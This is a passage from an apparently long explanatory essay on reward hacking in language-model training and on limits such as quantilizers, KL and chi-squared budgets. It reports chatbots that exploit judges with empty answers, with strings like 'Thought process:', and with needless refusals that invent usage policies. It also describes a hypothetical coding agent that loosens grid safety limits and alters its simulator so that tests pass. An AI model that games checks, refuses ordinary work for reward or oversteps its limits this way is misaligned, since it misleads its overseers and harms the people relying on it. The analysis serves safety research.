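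Much of the improvement predates the truncated answers. The earlier judge, trained on the original 160,000 examples, already had an average error rate of only 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the Qwen2.5-7B model it was built on, though the two used different prompts. Adding the truncated answers mainly removed the remaining high error rates, such as 11% for "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning.

The repair also works better against some strings than others. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, retested the smaller repaired judge and found that the ten original strings still almost never fooled it. They then tried a larger pool of short, natural strings that had fooled other judges. At least one of these fooled the repaired judge on about 2% of problems in two benchmarks and 9% to 10% in the other two. When they added the strings to a wrong solution instead of replacing the solution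 with them, the judge made no errors.

A more direct test is to train a chatbot against a repaired judge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a different judge, Qwen3-30B, to reject the strings they had found. They then trained a chatbot with half a billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, ten times with the original judge and ten times with the repaired one.

| | Original judge | Repaired judge |
|---|---|---|
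| Runs with at least 200 wrongly rewarded answers, out of 8,000 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average number of wrongly rewarded answers | 655 | 42 |
| Share of rewarded answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |

Li and colleagues call 200 wrong rewards a collapse, which is much milder than the 94% that Zhao and colleagues saw, but the chatbot found a similar exploit. In these runs and a matching set on GSM8K, 88% of the answers that the original judge wrongly rewarded were empty. The repair cut the number of such answers from 11,594 to 74, so in this case the defence carried over to an exploit that the chatbot found for itself, even though the team had trained the judge mainly on short strings and wrong answers.

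A judge can do well on tests with fixed strings and still be exploited during training. In Li and colleagues' test, each of the ten original strings fooled General-Verifier, a model built to compare answers, on at most 0.02% of problems. But when they used this judge to train a chatbot, all five runs collapsed. The chatbot wrote unfinished solutions with no final answer, and the judge made up an answer and approved it.

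### Retests on newer judges

Later models in the Qwen and Llama families were also easy to fool. Li and colleagues found that at least one of the ten original strings fooled Qwen3-30B on 79% to 98% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.3-70B on 33% to 99%. Counting a problem when any string works gives a higher rate than averaging over the strings, so these results don't show that judges had become worse.

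Lyu and colleagues tested two judges from 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of problems but a lone "{" on 84.7%, so a developer who tried only the openers would have thought it fairly safe. Qwen3.8-27B did better, at least against known exploits. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and the other strings on none. Neither team tested the leading proprietary models of 2026.

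Judges can also reward answers that are nearly useless but not short. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small judge that reasons before it scores, and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to measure true quality. Llama learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a note that the refusal was appropriate. The larger model gave these refusals high scores, even though its prompt included a rule against answers designed to get high scores.

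GPT-4.1, the default judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, made the same mistake. On the creative-writing prompts, it preferred the chatbot's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. In an experiment like Gao and colleagues', these refusals would count as a large improvement.

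## Budgets that limit harm in every direction

The chatbot that collapsed onto "Thought Process:" ended up giving, in more than nine cases out of ten, an answer that people rarely give. If its developers had instead capped the density ratio at 16, an answer that started with a probability of one in 10,000 could never have exceeded 16 in 10,000, however highly the judge scored it. The cap works without anyone knowing which direction leads to the proxy's errors, so it is the best reply to the claim that only the direction of a search matters.

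### A cap on how much likelier any output can become

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent, the quantilizer, that obeys such a cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts from a base distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top tenth when q = 0.1.

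Let p(a) be the base probability of action a. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction a probability of p(a)/q and every other action a probability of zero, apart from an adjustment for ties at the cut-off. Its probability P(a) therefore never exceeds p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any measure of harm that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought to write down. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

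Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof doesn't use the proxy's ranking, so the bound holds even if the proxy ranks actions backwards or an attacker designed it.

Among policies with the same guarantee against hidden harm, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score. Carey (2019) explains Taylor's argument for this in *When to use quantilization*. If a policy makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the guarantee fails, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. The quantilizer gives the actions with the highest proxy scores as much probability as this cap allows.

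Best-of-n has the same property with a factor of n. The chosen answer can't do more harm than all n answers drawn combined, and their expected total harm is n times the base level. This is true of any rule for choosing among them, even one designed to do harm.

With the same cap, a quantilizer raises the average proxy score slightly more than best-of-n does. If scores are normally distributed, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 raises the average by 1.97 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. A developer can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 1,600 answers and choosing at random among the 100 with the highest scores, which also keeps the cap at 16.

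### What a KL limit guarantees

Mroueh's limit of σ√(2·KL) also applies to losses, whatever the direction of the search, provided that the true value is light-tailed under the base policy. The proof uses an inequality that Aouad and colleagues apply to gains. For any quantity f that depends on the answer,

average of f under π ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log(average of e^f under π₀)

Let π_f be the base policy reweighted by e^f. The inequality holds because the right-hand side minus the left-hand side equals the KL divergence of π from π_f, which is never negative.

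Let L be the amount by which an answer's true value falls short of the base policy's average. Suppose the true value is light-tailed with scale σ, meaning that for every positive t,

log(average of e^(tL) under π₀) ≤ t²σ²/2

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly. Setting f = tL and dividing by t gives, for a budget of K nats,

average loss ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). So a budget of 1 nat can lower the average true value by at most 1.41σ. This holds for any proxy, because the derivation doesn't use it.

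The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, since the cloud of noisy pictures reached it exactly by moving straight towards the errors.

### A disaster with a base probability of one in a million

The two guarantees differ most for rare disasters. Suppose one answer in a million from the base policy is disastrous. The table gives the highest probability of disaster that each kind of policy could reach with the same KL divergence. These figures are calculated for this made-up case and don't come from any of the papers.

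| KL (nats) | Quantilizer | Best-of-n | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.2 in a million | 2 in a million (n = 2) | 2.1% |
| 1.0 | 2.7 in a million | about 6 in a million (n ≈ 6) | 9.5% |
| 1.8 | 6.3 in a million | 16 in a million (n = 16) | 16.5% |
| 5.9 | 368 in a million | 1,000 in a million (n = 1,000) | 48% |

The worst policy in the last column produces a disaster some of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. It works like the policy that reached an unlimited proxy score at a small KL divergence, and the same formula gives its KL. At 1 nat, disasters are 95,000 times as likely as under the base policy.

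This is consistent with the bound of σ√(2K), but it shows how easily someone could misapply it. If each disaster reduces true value by D and all other answers are equally good, the standard deviation of true value is 0.001D. Using that as σ would suggest a maximum loss of 0.0014D at 1 nat, but the actual loss can be 0.095D, 67 times as much. The smallest σ that satisfies the light-tail condition is about 0.19D, which gives a correct limit of 0.27D. A developer who estimated σ from 10,000 ordinary answers would most likely see no disasters and get an estimate of zero.

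Training would also find the worst policy only if the proxy rated disasters very highly. The ideal policy under a KL penalty weights answers by exp(score/β), so if scores span a range of R, no answer can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely. Clipping the scores so that R is 5β would cap this density ratio at about 148. In the run that collapsed onto "Thought Process:", the KL penalty was so weak that the cap before any rescaling was e¹⁰⁰, which is too high to offer any protection.

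### A penalty between KL and a strict cap

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of KL:

χ² = (average of π/π₀ under π) − 1

Chi-squared averages the density ratio instead of its logarithm, so a single answer that becomes far more likely adds much more to it than to KL divergence. For best-of-6 with continuous scores, χ² is 36/11 − 1, or about 2.3. A policy with that budget could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to at most 0.15%. That is about 250 times the ceiling for best-of-6, but far below the 9.5% that a KL budget of 1 nat allows.

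A chi-squared budget also limits harm without requiring light tails. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, average true value can't move by more than s√χ², where s is the standard deviation of true value under the base policy. In the disaster example, s is 0.001D, so the limit is 0.0015D, which matches the 0.15%.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising a proxy with this kind of penalty can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward. A simplified version with single answers shows why a correlation can be enough. Let U be the proxy score and V the true value, and choose the policy that maximises average U minus λχ². Its density ratio is

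π/π₀ = 1 + (U − average U)/(2λ)

provided that λ is large enough to keep this from going negative. The average true value then changes by

covariance of U and V under π₀ ÷ (2λ)

This is positive whenever the proxy and the true value are positively correlated under the base policy. The simple guarantee no longer holds when λ is too small, because the formula would then require negative probabilities. The exponential weighting from a KL penalty gives such a guarantee only for very small budgets, because it puts increasing weight on the highest scores, where the proxy and the true value may no longer be correlated.

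Laidlaw and colleagues study agents that take many actions in a row, and measure divergence from the base policy over the situations an agent gets into as well as the actions it takes. This matters because a slight change in each action can carry an agent somewhere that policy never goes. In all their test environments, penalising this broader divergence led to better true reward than penalising changes in the actions alone. Chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty and often achieved higher true reward. However, they estimate the divergence with a trained network, so the safeguard depends on a learned model that could be wrong about unusual behaviour.

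### Choosing the budget from the proxy's accuracy

Developers who use a cap of 1/q still have to choose q. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proposes deriving q from a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases like those it was trained on. Developers can get such a bound by testing the model on data held out of training.

The simplest version of the argument, which Gillen credits to Taylor, follows directly from the quantilizer's guarantee. If the proxy overrates actions from the base distribution by at most k on average, it overrates the quantilizer's actions by at most k/q on average. So

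average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/q

The developer picks the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. For example, let proxy scores be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let k be 0.05:

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the base) | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | −0.08 |
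| 0.01 | 2.67 | −2.33 |

The best q is about 0.1. The true value might keep rising with stricter selection, but this information isn't enough to guarantee that. In Gillen's more elaborate version, the agent has a probability distribution over possible true values, and the best policy sometimes also avoids the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too uncertain.

The method needs a fairly tight error bound. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% for a classifier of handwritten digits whose estimated error was 1.8%. If the bound in the example above were loose by the same factor, k would be 0.44, and no value of q would guarantee a true value above zero.

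An error bound that held for every policy, rather than on average for ordinary ones, would make this caution unnecessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if the proxy misjudges each policy by at most ε, the policy with the highest proxy score is within 2ε of the best one, because the proxy can overrate the chosen policy by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. The paper contrasts this with an error that is small only on tested examples and may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. The attacks on reward models show that developers usually face this second kind of error.

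In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) limit the direction of optimisation. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward each have one fixed direction of steepest ascent. Suppose the angle between the two directions is at most θ. At first the policy can follow the proxy's direction exactly, and true reward rises as long as θ is below 90 degrees. But frequencies can't fall below zero, so once the policy stops taking an action in some situation, it has to change direction, and proxy reward rises less steeply after each change.

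If the policy is now moving at an angle φ from the proxy's direction, the proxy reward climbs at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true reward's direction could be as far as φ + θ from the line of movement. It is certain to keep rising only while φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ

The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy's rate of climb drops below sin θ times its maximum. For the proxy whose error was ten times as steep as the true value, θ is 84.3 degrees, so training would have to stop as soon as the rate fell 0.5% below its maximum. For the proxy whose error was a tenth as steep, training could continue until the rate had fallen by 90%.

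Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial tasks, such as navigating a grid. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Stopping early prevented all of these declines, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task. If developers set θ too low, the worst case is as bad as not stopping at all.

Finding a safe θ for a reward model that scores text would be hard. The angle weights an error on an answer no one has ever seen as heavily as an error on a common one, but a test on the base policy's answers covers only the common ones. The experiment also used random mixtures of reward functions as proxies, rather than trained models with the kind of weaknesses that attackers find.

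### When the base policy is not safe

Each cap limits harm to a multiple of the harm the base policy does, so the caps are most useful against rare failures. If a base policy's programs are wrong 40% of the time, best-of-2 with a backwards proxy would be wrong 64% of the time, which is still within its cap of 2. Three of the reward models that Gui, Shao and colleagues tested made programming answers worse at best-of-2, and no density-ratio cap loose enough to allow useful selection would have ruled this out.

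Developers also need to know how rare serious failures are. If they examine 10,000 answers and find none, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. A cap of 16 would allow that rate to rise to about 0.5%.

A further problem arises if ordinary actions have large hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose that half of the base policy's actions have an unseen effect of +100 and the other half −100, so the average is 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might select only harmful actions, which would lower the average to −100. The theorem still holds but doesn't help, because the harm alone already averaged 50 under the base policy. Carey concludes that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, the only strategy with a guarantee is to imitate the base distribution. He considers it an open question whether any important tasks avoid this problem.

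A capped agent might also get around its cap by building a second agent without one. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will seldom do this if the action is very unlikely under the base distribution. By the theorem, if a person would write such a program once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would write one at most once in 100,000 times. This is reassuring only if the base probability is that low. Gillen accepts that quantilizers may create maximisers and suggests an extra penalty on gaining power.

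### Many choices in a row

When an agent makes several capped choices in a row, the caps multiply. If a disaster requires a particular sequence of 20 choices, and the base policy makes each one half the time, the disaster's base probability is about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each step can double the probability of every choice, which can make the disaster certain. The repeated search described earlier, which kept the best of 16 random steps 57 times, has a combined cap of 16⁵⁷, or about 10⁶⁹. Developers compound their caps in the same way when they train a chatbot in several rounds and treat the result of each round as the next base policy.

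If the harm from a sequence is the sum of the harms from its separate choices, total harm stays within 1/q times the base level. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions under an assumption of this kind, and gives an efficient way to compute the policy. But the assumption excludes disasters caused by a combination of individually harmless steps, such as a program that does damage only when all its lines are in place.

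The alternative is to cap the whole sequence. Gillen points out that an agent can still choose its actions one at a time if it samples each from the capped distribution over complete plans. This preserves the guarantee but leaves little room for optimisation at each step. If a chatbot spread a total cap of 16 evenly over an answer of 1,000 tokens, it could make each token only 0.28% more likely than before. It could instead use the whole cap at a few important points, as best-of-16 in effect does by comparing finished answers.

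### Large outcome spaces and the price of a tight limit

A tight cap puts good answers practically out of reach if the base policy almost never gives them, for example once in a billion attempts. With normally distributed scores, a cap of 16 limits the improvement in average score to 1.97 standard deviations, even if the proxy is perfect. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a theoretical reason to accept such losses when an agent is very capable.

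They consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes. One baseline is an agent that acts without information, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. Another is a highly competent agent that maximises an arbitrary reward function, and so might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. In their example, a coding agent for an energy grid is meant to reduce outages while passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass.

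Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold V:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · [V·log₂(V/b) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

Here b is slightly above the average value of maximising an arbitrary reward. The quantity p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to be right about a great many of them.

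With V = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p of one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset had 300,000. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest the designer would need millions or billions of terabytes, but they don't measure any of the quantities in the formula.

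The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that the information requirement would remain enormous, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. That is plausible for narrow groups but less so for a broad one such as "the grid keeps running", which a competent agent could bring about in many ways. A proxy that captured such broad groups would need far less information.

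Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem about limited optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best policies available without information, with a KL penalty for departing from them. If those policies aren't all equally good, then however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some penalty strength with which the agent does better than its starting point. A given reward model may still not help, since a backwards proxy does harm from the first step, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right penalty. Marklund and colleagues also accept that constraining an agent limits how much good it can do. They suggest that designers instead keep correcting the objective while the agent is at work, but their theorems don't cover this because they assume an objective fixed in advance.
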